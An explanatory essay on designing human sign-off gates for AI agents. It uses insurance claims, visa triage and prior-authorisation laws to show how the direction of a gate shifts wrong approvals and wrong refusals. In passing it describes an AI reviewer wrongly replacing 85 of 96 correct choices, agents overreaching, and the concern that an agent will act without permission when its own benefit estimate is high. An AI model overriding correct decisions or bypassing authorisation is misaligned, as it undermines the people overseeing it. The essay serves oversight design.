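# Which AI actions should need human sign-off: harmful or helpful, irreversible or reversible, acting or refraining

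## What a sign-off rule is and the three directions it can point

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running commands, sending messages or deciding insurance claims. A sign-off rule determines which of those actions the agent may take alone and which need a person's approval first. Many of these rules point in only one direction, meaning they require approval for one kind of action but not for its opposite. For example, an insurer may let its agent pay claims alone but require approval for every denial, and a software company may let its agent create files but require approval before it deletes one. Each approval takes a reviewer's time, so the rule's direction determines which actions reviewers spend their time on.

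### From proposal to signature

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that deploy agents. The framework notes that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. A language model does the planning, and it can call software tools such as a database query, an email account or a payment form.

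*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives a view of the current state, decides on an action, executes it through a tool, observes the result and revises its plan. For example, an agent that handles claims for an insurance fund might read a new claim, compare it with the policy and conclude that the fund should pay. The model then produces a request, say to transfer $1,200 to a certain account, but no money moves until the surrounding software carries it out.

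A gate is a point at which the software holds a proposed action until a person or a checking program lets it through. In the simplest version, which *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes for agents that run scientific computing jobs, the agent shows the user the action and waits for a yes or no. Often, rules sort the actions first. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), some rules always block an action, others always allow it, and actions that neither kind covers go to a person. A sign-off is that person's explicit approval before the action takes effect.

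A sign-off rule requires approval before an action, which excludes much of what organisations call human oversight. An insurer whose staff check a sample of last week's payments is conducting a review, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a separate pattern from approval in advance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of the roles people play in running AI systems, distinguishes between a person who is a necessary causal link in each decision and one who can intervene without taking part in every decision. Sign-off makes the person a necessary link, but it guarantees only a signature, because someone who approves every request without reading it is a necessary link too.

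A request for approval may also go unanswered. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for policy software in companies, gives each request three possible outcomes: approved, rejected and timeout. The default is what happens if no one intervenes or answers. An unanswered request lapses under a default-refuse policy and goes ahead under a default-act policy. *UPA* describes the purpose of sign-off as separating an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to approve it, so the claims agent can fill in the payment order but only the claims manager can release it.

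### Why some steps have to go ungated

A rule that sent every step to a person would leave little reason to have an agent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the core tension is that agents have to work autonomously to be useful, while people need to keep meaningful control over how they work. The tension is acute because one task can involve many steps. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, give the example of a programmer who asks a coding agent to reorganise the part of a program that handles logins. The request can set off dozens of approval prompts, one for each file the agent writes, command it runs and outside service it calls.

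The requests also compete for the reviewer's time. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a procurement manager has several agents, each handling a different purchase and all relying on the manager for answers. A question that an agent could have settled alone may then delay one that only the manager can settle. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) also considers fatigue. Suppose one guard program sends five of a coding agent's actions to a reviewer each day and another sends five hundred. Turan argues that the second guard may be more dangerous, although most people would call it safer, because by the three-hundredth routine approval the reviewer is tired and in the habit of clicking yes, and a harmful action that arrives later goes through. This argument rests on a model of a tiring reviewer, and real reviewers may tire differently, but time spent on one request is still unavailable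 for the others.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors, says in its companion report on agents that people cannot approve each action in a long chain. They should instead make decisions at defined points, which the organisation chooses by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls the criteria for pausing an agent an escalation policy and treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention. IMDA describes a scale that runs from a person who approves every action to a person who only observes and perhaps audits afterwards. In between, the agent needs approval only at significant or critical steps, which someone has to define.

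### Three ways to draw the line

A sign-off rule can be one-sided, meaning it applies to one direction of a choice and leaves the opposite direction free. In *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for ranking households that need humanitarian aid, the system may build a queue for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own." This rule separates adverse decisions, which leave the person they are about worse off, from favourable ones, which leave that person better off. A rule could also point the other way. For example, a fund that feared fraud might let its agent refuse claims alone and require a human signature for every payment.

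A rule that requires a signature for "adverse decisions" has to name the party it is meant to protect, because a decision that is adverse to one party can favour another. When the claims agent denies a claim, the claimant loses and the fund keeps its money. IMDA describes the same conflict between two agents inside one company, where a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Some decisions are also about more than one person. If the fund pays a pedestrian injured by a policyholder's car, the payment is favourable to the pedestrian and may be adverse to the driver, whose premium rises.

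A sign-off rule can also separate irreversible steps from reversible ones. IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanent deletion, outgoing messages and payments. Between the two are compensable steps, whose effects someone can make up for well enough that any remaining loss is acceptable, as when a fund pays a late claim with interest. In *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, a party that can already restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. By that test, even a denial that the claimant overturns on appeal is compensable at best, because the claimant has read the letter and may have borrowed money because of it. Lawyers and insurers would ordinarily say that the appeal reverses the decision, and for a claimant who can wait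 for the money, the difference between reversal and compensation is small.

The remaining distinction is between acting and refraining. The rule in *PegasusAI Studio* comes close to drawing it. An agent may read logs and documentation freely but generally needs confirmation for actions that change something, so doing nothing requires no sign-off.

Refraining is harder to identify than it seems, because it depends on what would have happened anyway. If the fund pays a disability benefit every month until someone stops it, the agent has to issue a command to end it, which is plainly an act. If the benefit instead lapses each month unless someone renews it, the agent can end it by doing nothing. The claimant loses the same money on the same day in both cases, but a rule that requires sign-off only for acts would cover only the command. Whether ending the benefit counts as an act therefore depends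 on how the payment system was designed, perhaps years earlier and for bookkeeping reasons.

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in asking whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an actor who spoils a performance by not turning up, which looks like doing harm through inaction, and a donor who lets a child starve by phoning to cancel a direct debit, which looks like allowing harm through action. Both classifications are disputed. One natural test is whether the harm would still occur without the agent. If it would, the agent merely allowed it. The entry reports a counterexample in which a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test counts the king as doing the harm, although he clearly only allowed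 it. The same problem arises whenever a claims agent has replaced a clerk. If the agent fails to renew a benefit that the clerk would have renewed, the test counts the agent as doing harm.

Requiring sign-off for refraining also has a practical obstacle, because a gate holds an agent's proposals and an agent that refrains doesn't propose anything. The software has to turn the inaction into a request to a person, for example by asking the day before an appeal deadline whether the agent may let it pass.

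### The claims agent's steps

The table sorts six things the claims agent might do or leave undone.

| Step | For the claimant | For the fund | Can anyone undo it? | Act or refraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny a claim | Adverse | Saves money | Yes, on appeal | Act |
| Pay a claim | Favourable | A cost | Hardly; the money is difficult to claw back | Act |
| Let the claimant's appeal deadline pass | Adverse | Saves money | No | Refraining |
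| Delete the only copy of the claimant's evidence | Adverse | No direct effect | No | Act |
| Leave a claim in the queue overnight | Slightly adverse | No direct effect | Yes, the next morning | Refraining |
| Let the deadline for recovering an overpayment pass | Favourable | A cost | No | Refraining |

The three distinctions are independent, so knowing where a step falls on two of them does not tell you where it falls on the third. Letting the appeal deadline pass is adverse to the claimant, cannot be reversed, and involves refraining rather than acting. Deleting the evidence differs only because it is an act, and leaving the claim overnight differs only because it is reversible. Letting the recovery deadline pass differs only because it favours the claimant.

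Because the three directions are independent, one-sided gates that all sound cautious can contradict each other. A gate on decisions adverse to the claimant requires sign-off for the denial but not for the payment. A gate on irreversible steps requires it for the payment but not for the denial, since an appeal can correct a denial. A gate on acts requires it for both, but not for letting the appeal deadline pass, which may harm the claimant more than the original denial did.

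The fund still has to choose even if it combines the distinctions. If it requires a signature for any step that is either adverse to the claimant or irreversible, the steps in all six rows need one, and the reviewer is back to reading everything. If it requires a signature only for steps that are both, the agent can do its two main tasks, paying and denying claims, without sign-off.

None of the distinctions measures size. Denying a $50 claim and denying a $500,000 claim belong in the same row. Waghmare and Sufi distinguish reversibility from severity and authorisation, and note that a step someone can later compensate for may still do serious harm in the meantime. A fund can add a money threshold to any of these rules, but the threshold does not determine which direction the rule should point.

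### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

Any gate makes two kinds of mistake, and the usual names for them are easy to confuse. Turan calls a dangerous action that goes through a "miss" and a safe one that goes to a person a "false alarm". Wang and colleagues use "false positive" for a legitimate action that a safeguard blocks. But in an office that tests claims for eligibility, a positive result means that the claimant qualifies, so a false positive is the opposite mistake, a payment to someone who does not qualify. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* uses "under-classification" for blocking safe actions and "over-classification" for letting dangerous ones through, which readers could easily reverse.

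A wrong approval lets through something that should have been stopped, and a wrong refusal stops something that should have gone ahead. These terms can still be ambiguous, because the reviewer judges the agent's proposed steps, and a step may itself be a refusal. If the agent proposes to deny a valid claim and the reviewer signs off, the reviewer has wrongly approved the step, and the claim has been wrongly refused. It is therefore always worth saying whether the mistake concerns the step or the claim.

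The mistakes also affect different people. Wrongly approving a claim costs the fund money, and therefore everyone who pays premiums, while wrongly refusing one harms a single claimant, who may have no other way to pay for treatment. If people had time to review every claim, a fund could guard against both mistakes. But suppose its agent handles a thousand claims a day and the one person in the office can read only forty files with care. The fund then has to choose whether those forty should be denials, payments, or cases in which a deadline is about to expire.

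## How the direction of a gate decides which errors it removes

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, modelled managers who sometimes reject good investment projects and accept bad ones. They showed that how an organisation arranges its managers affects which mistake it makes more often, even if the managers stay the same. Applied to the insurance fund, their model implies that a gate on approvals removes wrong approvals and adds wrong refusals, while a gate on refusals does the opposite.

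### Two judges in series or in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz compare two arrangements of two judges. In a hierarchy, the second judge sees only the projects that the first accepted, and a project goes ahead only if both accept it. In a polyarchy, the second judge sees only the projects that the first rejected, and one acceptance is enough.

Suppose each judge says yes to a certain kind of project with probability f. A hierarchy needs two yeses, so it accepts with probability f². A polyarchy rejects only if both judges say no, which has probability (1 − f)², so it accepts with probability 1 − (1 − f)². If f is 0.95, the hierarchy accepts about 90% of such projects and the polyarchy 99.75%. If f is 0.2, the figures are 4% and 36%. The hierarchy accepts fewer projects of every kind, good or bad.

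Sign-off on approvals is a hierarchy, because the fund pays only if the agent and the reviewer both say yes. Sign-off on refusals is a polyarchy. A refusal needs two noes, so a single yes gets the claimant the money. In a 1985 draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz state more generally that accepting on any one approval is the same as rejecting only on a unanimous veto.

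### A month of claims

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 claims a day, or 20,000 in twenty working days, and 18,000 of those are valid. Suppose also that the agent and the human reviewer each approve 95% of valid claims and 20% of invalid ones, and that their errors are independent. Approving an invalid claim counts as a wrong approval, and refusing a valid one counts as a wrong refusal, whether the agent or the reviewer does it.

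| Rule | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 900 | 400 | 0 |
| Gate on refusals | 45 | 720 | 2,500 |
| Gate on approvals | 1,755 | 80 | 17,500 |

Without a gate, the agent refuses 5% of the valid claims (900) and pays 20% of the invalid ones (400). A gate on refusals sends the reviewer those 900 valid claims and the 1,600 invalid claims the agent rightly refused. The reviewer approves 855 of the valid claims but also 320 of the invalid ones, which raises wrong approvals from 400 to 720.

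A gate on approvals sends the reviewer 17,100 valid claims and 400 invalid ones. The reviewer stops 320 of the invalid claims but also refuses 855 valid ones that the agent would have paid. The fund makes 1,835 mistakes in total, compared with 1,300 without the gate. Adding a competent reviewer can therefore increase the number of mistakes, though the gate may still be worthwhile if a wrong approval is much more expensive than a wrong refusal.

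Replacing the agent with a human reviewer would not reduce the errors, because a reviewer who decided all 20,000 claims alone would also make 900 wrong refusals and 400 wrong approvals.

Some evidence suggests that real organisations behave this way. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) tested a model of this kind on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. As the model predicted, a fund's decision structure affected how often it missed good investments and how often it bought bad ones.

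An AI reviewer can also spoil correct decisions, as the second reader does with 855 valid claims. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, had one language model review another's choice among seven policy options. The correct choice was the one that did best for everyone among those that satisfied a protected constraint. When the reviewer was free to replace any choice, it changed 85 of 96 correct choices to worse ones, and this happened with both models Ali tested. Ali then let the reviewer replace a choice only if it documented a breach of the constraint and a replacement that complied, which a program checked. All 96 correct choices survived, and the reviewer found the best replacement for a breach just as often as before.

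In a second task, selecting public projects, however, the narrower rule blocked the reviewer from improving choices that were permissible but not the best. Among such cases, the share that ended in the best choice fell by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other. Which rule works better therefore depends on how often the first decision is already right. A fund whose approvals are mostly accurate could adapt the narrower rule by requiring its reviewer to name the policy term that a payment would breach before refusing it.

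### The break-even ratio

To choose between the gates, the fund has to compare the two mistakes. Let R be the cost of a wrong refusal and A the cost of a wrong approval, counting harm to claimants as well as to the fund. The gate on refusals costs 45R + 720A, and the gate on approvals costs 1,755R + 80A. The gate on approvals is cheaper when

1,755R + 80A < 45R + 720A,

which simplifies to A > (1,710 ÷ 640)R. Ignoring the cost of reviews, the fund should gate approvals only if a wrong approval costs more than about 2.67 times as much as a wrong refusal.

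*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) offers a way to interpret this condition. If two judges looked at every claim, they would agree on most of them, and the two gates would differ only on the rest. These split claims are paid under the gate on refusals and refused under the gate on approvals. In the example, the judges split on 1,710 valid claims and 640 invalid ones. About 73% of split claims are valid, so refusing them makes sense only if paying an invalid claim is much worse than refusing a valid one.

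The ratio depends heavily on the mix of claims. If v is the share of valid claims, a the chance that a judge approves a valid claim and b the chance that a judge approves an invalid one, the break-even is

v × a(1 − a) ÷ [(1 − v) × b(1 − b)].

If half the claims are invalid instead of a tenth, the break-even ratio falls from 2.67 to about 0.30, and the fund should gate approvals even if a wrong approval is only a third as bad as a wrong refusal. If 99% of claims are valid, the ratio rises to about 29. Two offices with the same software and equally able staff could therefore be right to gate opposite decisions, and one office might have to switch from gating refusals to gating approvals during a wave of fraud.

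### Adding the cost of review

The gate on approvals needs seven times as many reviews as the gate on refusals, because most claims are valid and the agent approves most of them. About a third of the reviews of refusals reverse the refusal of a valid claim, while fewer than one in fifty reviews of approvals stops an invalid claim.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add the cost of review to the model. In a hierarchy, the second judge reviews more cases when the first approves more, and in a polyarchy fewer. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the fund $1,000 and each review costs $50. The gate on refusals saves $855,000 in wrong refusals and costs $125,000 in reviews, a net saving of $730,000. It is better than no gate if the 320 extra wrong approvals it causes cost less than about $2,280 each. The gate on approvals costs $875,000 in reviews and adds $855,000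 in wrong refusals, so it is better than no gate only if the 320 wrong approvals it prevents would have cost more than about $5,400 each.

If a wrong approval costs between $2,280 and $5,400, the fund does best with no gate. This range exists only because reviews cost money. If they were free, the gate on refusals would beat having no gate when a wrong approval costs less than the break-even amount, and the gate on approvals would when it costs more.

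The fund may also be unable to pay for more reviews. One person who can carefully read forty files a day will read 800 in the month. If that person reviewed a random selection of refusals, they would rescue about 274 valid claims and let through about 102 invalid ones. If they reviewed approvals instead, they would stop about 15 invalid claims and turn away about 39 valid ones. The gate on approvals also makes more people wait. Sah and Stiglitz note in their 1988 paper that a hierarchy loses the most from delay, since every accepted project has passed through every layer. A gate on approvals would hold up every claimant who eventually receives money, while a gate on refusals would delay only those whom the agent wanted to turn down.

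With enough reviewers, the fund could reduce both mistakes at once. If one person reads every claim, and a second reads and decides the 2,350 on which the first person and the agent disagree, wrong refusals fall to about 131 and wrong approvals to 208, but this takes 22,350 reviews. Sah and Stiglitz proved in *Human Fallibility* that an organisation can get as close to perfect decisions as it likes by adding layers of fallible judges in the right pattern, provided the judges do better than chance. In practice, the cost of the judges limits how many layers it can add.

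### When the reviewer follows the AI

All these figures assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's, as Sah and Stiglitz assume of their judges. This assumption can fail when the reviewer sees the agent's recommendation, because the reviewer may adopt it.

Suppose the reviewer follows the agent in 80% of cases and judges independently in the other 20%. With a gate on refusals, the reviewer independently judges only 180 of the 900 valid claims that the agent refused, and approves 171 of them. Wrong refusals fall from 900 to 729, rather than to the 45 that would remain if the reviewer judged every case independently. The reviewer also independently judges 320 of the 1,600 invalid claims and approves 64, so wrong approvals rise from 400 to 464. A gate on approvals weakens in the same way, leaving 336 wrong approvals and 1,071 wrong refusals.

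Copying doesn't change the break-even of 2.67, because it shrinks the benefit and the harm of each gate by the same factor. But it makes review much worse value for money. If each review still costs $50, the gate on refusals beats having no gate only when a wrong approval costs less than about $720, and the gate on approvals does so only when a wrong approval costs more than about $16,300. Between those figures, now a very wide range, either gate costs the fund more than it saves.

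The fund might try to detect copying by counting how often its reviewer overturns the agent. In the example, an independent reviewer would overturn 47% of the refusals, and one who copies 80% of the time would overturn about 9%. But a low figure could also arise without copying, if the reviewer and the agent are both misled by the same thing, such as a badly designed claim form. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, models both possibilities and finds a case with two judges in which the public record looks the same either way. The two causes need different remedies. Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's prevents copying, but it doesn't prevent the mistakes caused by the form.

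Shared mistakes matter even more if the fund uses a second AI system as the reviewer. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. They measured how far the models' errors coincide on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means the models in effect share one judgement. Repeated runs of the same model had a median of 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs barely improved on a single run. Openly downloadable models from different families averaged about 0.6. A checker from another developer is therefore more useful than a second copy of the claims agent, but considerably less useful than the independent judge in the table.

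Li and Hai also compared ways of setting how many approvals a panel of models should require. Majority rule gave an average loss of 60.25. Setting the number by the relative severity of the two mistakes, while still treating the models as independent, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations between the models reduced it to 50.77. On these tasks, most of the reduction came from making the rule guard against the more serious mistake.

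How well a reviewer catches mistakes also depends on which mistakes the AI leaves. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), a study of face recognition, people checked pairs of faces that an algorithm had wrongly matched. Stricter settings produced fewer wrong matches, but those that remained were harder for people to spot. If the same is true of claims, a fund that improves its agent can't assume its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

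### Acting, asking or refraining

A one-sided gate sends either every approval or every refusal to the reviewer, however confident the agent is. An agent can instead ask only when it is unsure. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment.

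Horvitz's rule begins with four utilities, which are numbers expressing how good each outcome is for the user. The program acts or refrains, and the user either wants the action or doesn't. If p is the probability that the user wants it, the expected utilities are:

- acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- refraining: p × u(refrain, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(refrain, unwanted)

Let H be the harm of an unwanted action, u(refrain, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and let B be the benefit of a wanted one, u(act, wanted) − u(refrain, wanted). Setting the two expected utilities equal and solving for p gives the threshold

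p* = H ÷ (H + B).

The program should act if the probability that the user wants the action is above p*, and otherwise refrain. If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should act only when it is more than 90% sure. Horvitz notes that the threshold is higher when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted interruption is worse, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because a missed opportunity is worse.

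Asking is a third option with two utilities of its own. Suppose a claimant writes to the fund, "Please don't worry about the physiotherapy bill." The agent estimates an 80% probability that she wants to withdraw her claim. The utilities below are invented and use a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agent's choice | She wants to withdraw | She does not | Expected utility at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the claim | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
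| Ask her | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Leave the claim open | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 |

If the agent couldn't ask, H would be 1 and B would be 0.4, so the threshold would be 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 71%. At 80% the agent would close the claim and be wrong one time in five. When the agent can ask, the same formula applies to each pair of neighbouring options. Asking beats leaving the claim open above 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.35), or about 22%, and closing the claim beats asking above 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%, so asking is best between those two values.

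The band shrinks as questions reduce utility more, and it can vanish. If each question reduced utility by 0.3, because the claimant had already answered several that week, asking would have a utility of 0.7 whatever she wanted. At every probability, either closing the claim or leaving it open would then do better.

A one-sided gate is an extreme case of Horvitz's rule. Requiring sign-off for every action sets the upper threshold at 100%, which is right only if asking before a wanted action is no worse than simply taking it. Requiring sign-off for every decision to refrain sets the lower threshold at zero, which is right only if asking about an unwanted action is no worse than silently refraining. Asking is usually worse in both cases, so under the rule the agent can act or refrain without asking when it is nearly certain which the user wants.

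The rule needs a trustworthy probability, and it treats the utility of asking as given. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model lists what the user might want, simulates the possible answers to a question and estimates how much an answer would improve its final choice on average. It asks only if that improvement exceeds the utility lost by asking. In the physiotherapy case, a truthful answer would raise the expected utility from 0.80 to 1.0, so a question is worth asking if it lowers utility by less than 0.2. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

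A question has no value if every plausible answer leads to the same action, even when the agent is unsure what the user wants. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around this point and finds that agents can recognise their uncertainty and still choose the wrong next step, such as asking when one action would suit every possible preference.

One objection to deciding about permission this way is that the agent will go ahead without asking whenever its own estimate of the benefit is high enough. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's approach to language-model agents, therefore rejects treating authorisation as a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. It proposes instead that the organisation first decide which actions the agent may take, and that the thresholds apply only to those. The objection is strongest where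 the agent's estimates are least reliable. A threshold is probably enough for closing a claim that the claimant can reopen with a phone call.

The two models also differ in what they assume about the person being asked. Horvitz's user knows whether she wants the meeting, so her answer settles the matter. A claims reviewer, like the AI, has to judge a fact without seeing it directly and can get it wrong, so asking the reviewer is worth less than the table for the physiotherapy bill suggests.

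### What the two models leave out

Neither model properly accounts for irreversibility. Sah and Stiglitz treat a rejection by both judges as final, but a claimant can appeal a refusal, whereas the fund can rarely recover a payment. If half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and win, wrong refusals do less harm on average and the case for gating approvals becomes stronger. Horvitz recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when an error would be hard to undo, and a designer can give such an error a low utility. But his threshold compares acting now with not acting now, so it omits the value of waiting for more information before an irreversible step.

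The basic calculations also assume that each judge behaves the same way under every rule. In the 1985 draft, Sah and Stiglitz let the judges adjust. A judge in a hierarchy knows that someone else will check every acceptance, and so can be more lenient than a judge in a polyarchy, whose acceptance is final. This can overturn the earlier results. With fixed judges, a larger share of bad projects favours the hierarchy, but in one example with judges who adjust, the polyarchy earns more whenever fewer than half the projects are good. If a fund tunes its agent after installing a gate, the numbers in the table will therefore probably change.

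Jury theorists have found a related problem with unanimity rules. A juror's vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict, and a juror who reasons this way may take the others' votes as evidence of guilt and set aside private doubts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that such voting can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may convict more innocent people. But the result depends on the details of the model. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds the possibility of a mistrial, or limited discussion among jurors, and identifies conditions under which jurors vote sincerely and unanimity outperforms every other rule.

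A claims reviewer who must sign off on the agent's approvals is in much the same position as the juror. When the agent has approved a claim and the reviewer thinks it invalid, the claim is still valid 73% of the time. Even a diligent, alert reviewer who knew this and wanted to be right as often as possible would sign every approval. If a wrong approval is worse than a wrong refusal, the fund can give the reviewer a reason to refuse by making that clear. Claimants and staff may also respond to a gate, for instance by steering cases towards the outcome that nobody checks.

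Both models also assume that people answer the thousandth request as carefully as the first, unlike Turan's reviewer, who tires. A gate on approvals, with its 17,500 reviews, would tire a reviewer much sooner than a gate on refusals. The example's 20% error rate may also be too low. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants approved between 40% and 67% of the overreaching actions that an agent submitted to them, depending on how the experimenters had set up the permissions. If the claims reviewer approved 67% of invalid claims, the gate on approvals would leave about 267 wrong approvals instead of 80, and would still reject 855 valid claims that the agent would have paid.

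## Systems that may approve alone but need a person to refuse

Several public bodies and insurers already require human sign-off for refusals. In New Zealand and Canada, the software cannot even propose a refusal, so it either approves a case or passes it to staff.

### New Zealand's accident insurer

The Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) is New Zealand's public insurer for accident injuries, whoever was at fault. Until 2018, its staff processed more than two million claims a year by hand. Staff accepted over 96% of the claims, and about 90% needed no further information. ACC (2018) therefore designed a system that would accept the straightforward claims and leave the rest to staff.

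Fixed rules first send specialist claims, such as those for hearing loss or injuries caused by medical treatment, to dedicated teams. For the remaining claims, a statistical model built from 12 million past claims estimates the probability that ACC would accept. The diagnosis counts for more than everything else combined. The model also uses how long the claimant waited before claiming, the record of the clinic that lodged the claim, certain words in the description of the accident and, to a small extent, the claimant's age.

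If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts the claim. If the score is just below, a second model estimates the claim's complexity, and the system still accepts simple claims because ACC considers that they cost too little to justify a closer look. If the score is well below the threshold, the claim goes to staff even if it is simple.

ACC gave very rare diagnoses a large negative weight so that a person always sees those claims. A claim with several diagnoses goes to staff if any of them scores too low, so someone claiming for both a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning waits for a person to look at the whole claim. ACC can also revisit an acceptance when new information arrives, which limits the cost of a wrong approval.

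ACC's *Your Official Information Act request* (2022), a reply to a member of the public, includes ACC's October 2019 internal review of the system's first year. The system had taken 1.18 million claims from lodgement to acceptance. At first ACC set the threshold so that the system accepted 70% of non-specialist claims. ACC received 40,000 to 50,000 new claims a week, about 95% of them non-specialist, so roughly 11,000 to 14,000 a week were left for staff, and the team struggled. ACC lowered the threshold after four weeks and again in early 2019, until the system accepted 90%. By the same arithmetic, referrals fell to between 4,000 and 5,000 a week.

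ACC did this because its checks had found few mistakes. Each week staff look at about 650 claims that the system has accepted and forward any doubtful ones to assessors. By the time of the review they had checked 37,000 claims, and the assessors had declined 7. At that rate, the 1.18 million automated claims would include about 220 wrong approvals. In most of the seven, the accident described could not have caused the injury, and the model had no way to detect this. ACC's consultants had advised rebuilding the models if checks found more than 30 wrong approvals in 20,000 claims, and the worst stretch had 5.

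The rate is low largely because most of the claims should be accepted, so a system that accepted everything would usually be right. It also includes only the errors that staff could spot, mostly from the same form the model had read. The review gives no matching figure for wrong refusals, which only staff can make under this arrangement.

ACC also didn't report how long the referred claims took, but its averages allow a rough estimate. The share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%, while the average time to approve a simple claim fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5. If both figures describe the same claims, those not approved within an hour took 34 to 36 hours on average, compared with at most 17.5 before. This doesn't mean that any particular claim took twice as long, because the easiest ones had left the slower group. But the drop of an hour and a half in the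 overall average shows little about how long people waited when the system didn't approve their claims at once.

According to ACC's *Explaining your claim information*, a page for claimants last updated in March 2024, the system still does not decline any claims, and claimants who ask for their file can see a log of the rules and scores that affected the decision.

### Canada's visa triage

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department that decides visa applications, splits each decision into two parts. Eligibility concerns the conditions of the visa, such as whether a visitor is likely to leave when it expires. Admissibility concerns reasons to keep someone out, such as a criminal record. Since 2018, software has sorted visitor visa applications from China and India and approved eligibility for routine ones. IRCC extended this to every other country in January 2022.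 An officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. If the software doesn't approve eligibility, the officer assesses that too.

A person must therefore approve or refuse every visitor visa, and the rule that software may approve alone but not refuse applies only to eligibility. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two exceptions in which software can give the final approval. One is the electronic travel authorisation, a light check on air travellers who don't need a visa, and the other was a temporary emergency scheme for people leaving Ukraine.

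The software cannot refuse anyone, but an officer might still take a missing approval as a warning. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing for the minister, no tool may recommend a refusal, and officers are taught that a missing approval is not a reason to refuse. The department's impact assessment adds that officers don't see the triage rules or the software's analysis of a case. This should make officers less likely to copy the software's judgment, which would weaken their review, but an officer who has to assess eligibility can still infer that the software did not approve it. IRCC could measure the effect by mixing some applications that the software would have approved into officers' caseloads and counting how many they refuse.

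*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, compared that impact assessment with 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. IRCC had rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it automates only positive decisions. Applicants wrote mostly about other things, such as how much money in the bank was enough, which they tried to work out from each other's refusals, and waiting times, which some put at more than a year. One pregnant woman was deciding whether to risk another application so her parents could be there for the birth.

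Das and colleagues conclude that triage speeds up cases that were already easy and offers little to people with the most at stake. The design makes that plausible, but the posts can't show how the software changed anyone's wait. Only about 5% of the posts dealt specifically with visitor visas, people with problems are probably more likely to post, and the researchers present the posts as individual accounts, not as representative opinion. If officers spend the time they save on harder files, applicants with those files may wait less than before, even as the gap between their waits and those of routine applicants grows.

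The study makes a stronger case against the reasoning in the impact assessment. A visa that arrives after the wedding is useless to the guest, even though nobody refused it. Software that isn't allowed to refuse applications can therefore still harm people, because it also helps decide who has to wait.

### American laws on medical denials

American health insurers pay for certain treatments only if the doctor gets their agreement first, which is called prior authorisation. An insurer may refuse because it judges the treatment not medically necessary for the patient. Since 2024, a growing number of states have allowed only clinicians to refuse on that ground, while still letting insurers use software to approve requests.

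California's Physicians Make Decisions Act of 2024 was an early example. According to a California State Senate summary, only a licensed physician, or another clinician competent in the matter, may deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes four more laws, with important differences in wording. In Nebraska, an algorithm may not be the "sole basis" of a denial. An insurer could comply even if software read the file, recommended a denial and drafted the letter, as long as a clinician then agreed. Arizona's law doesn't mention AI, but it requires the insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

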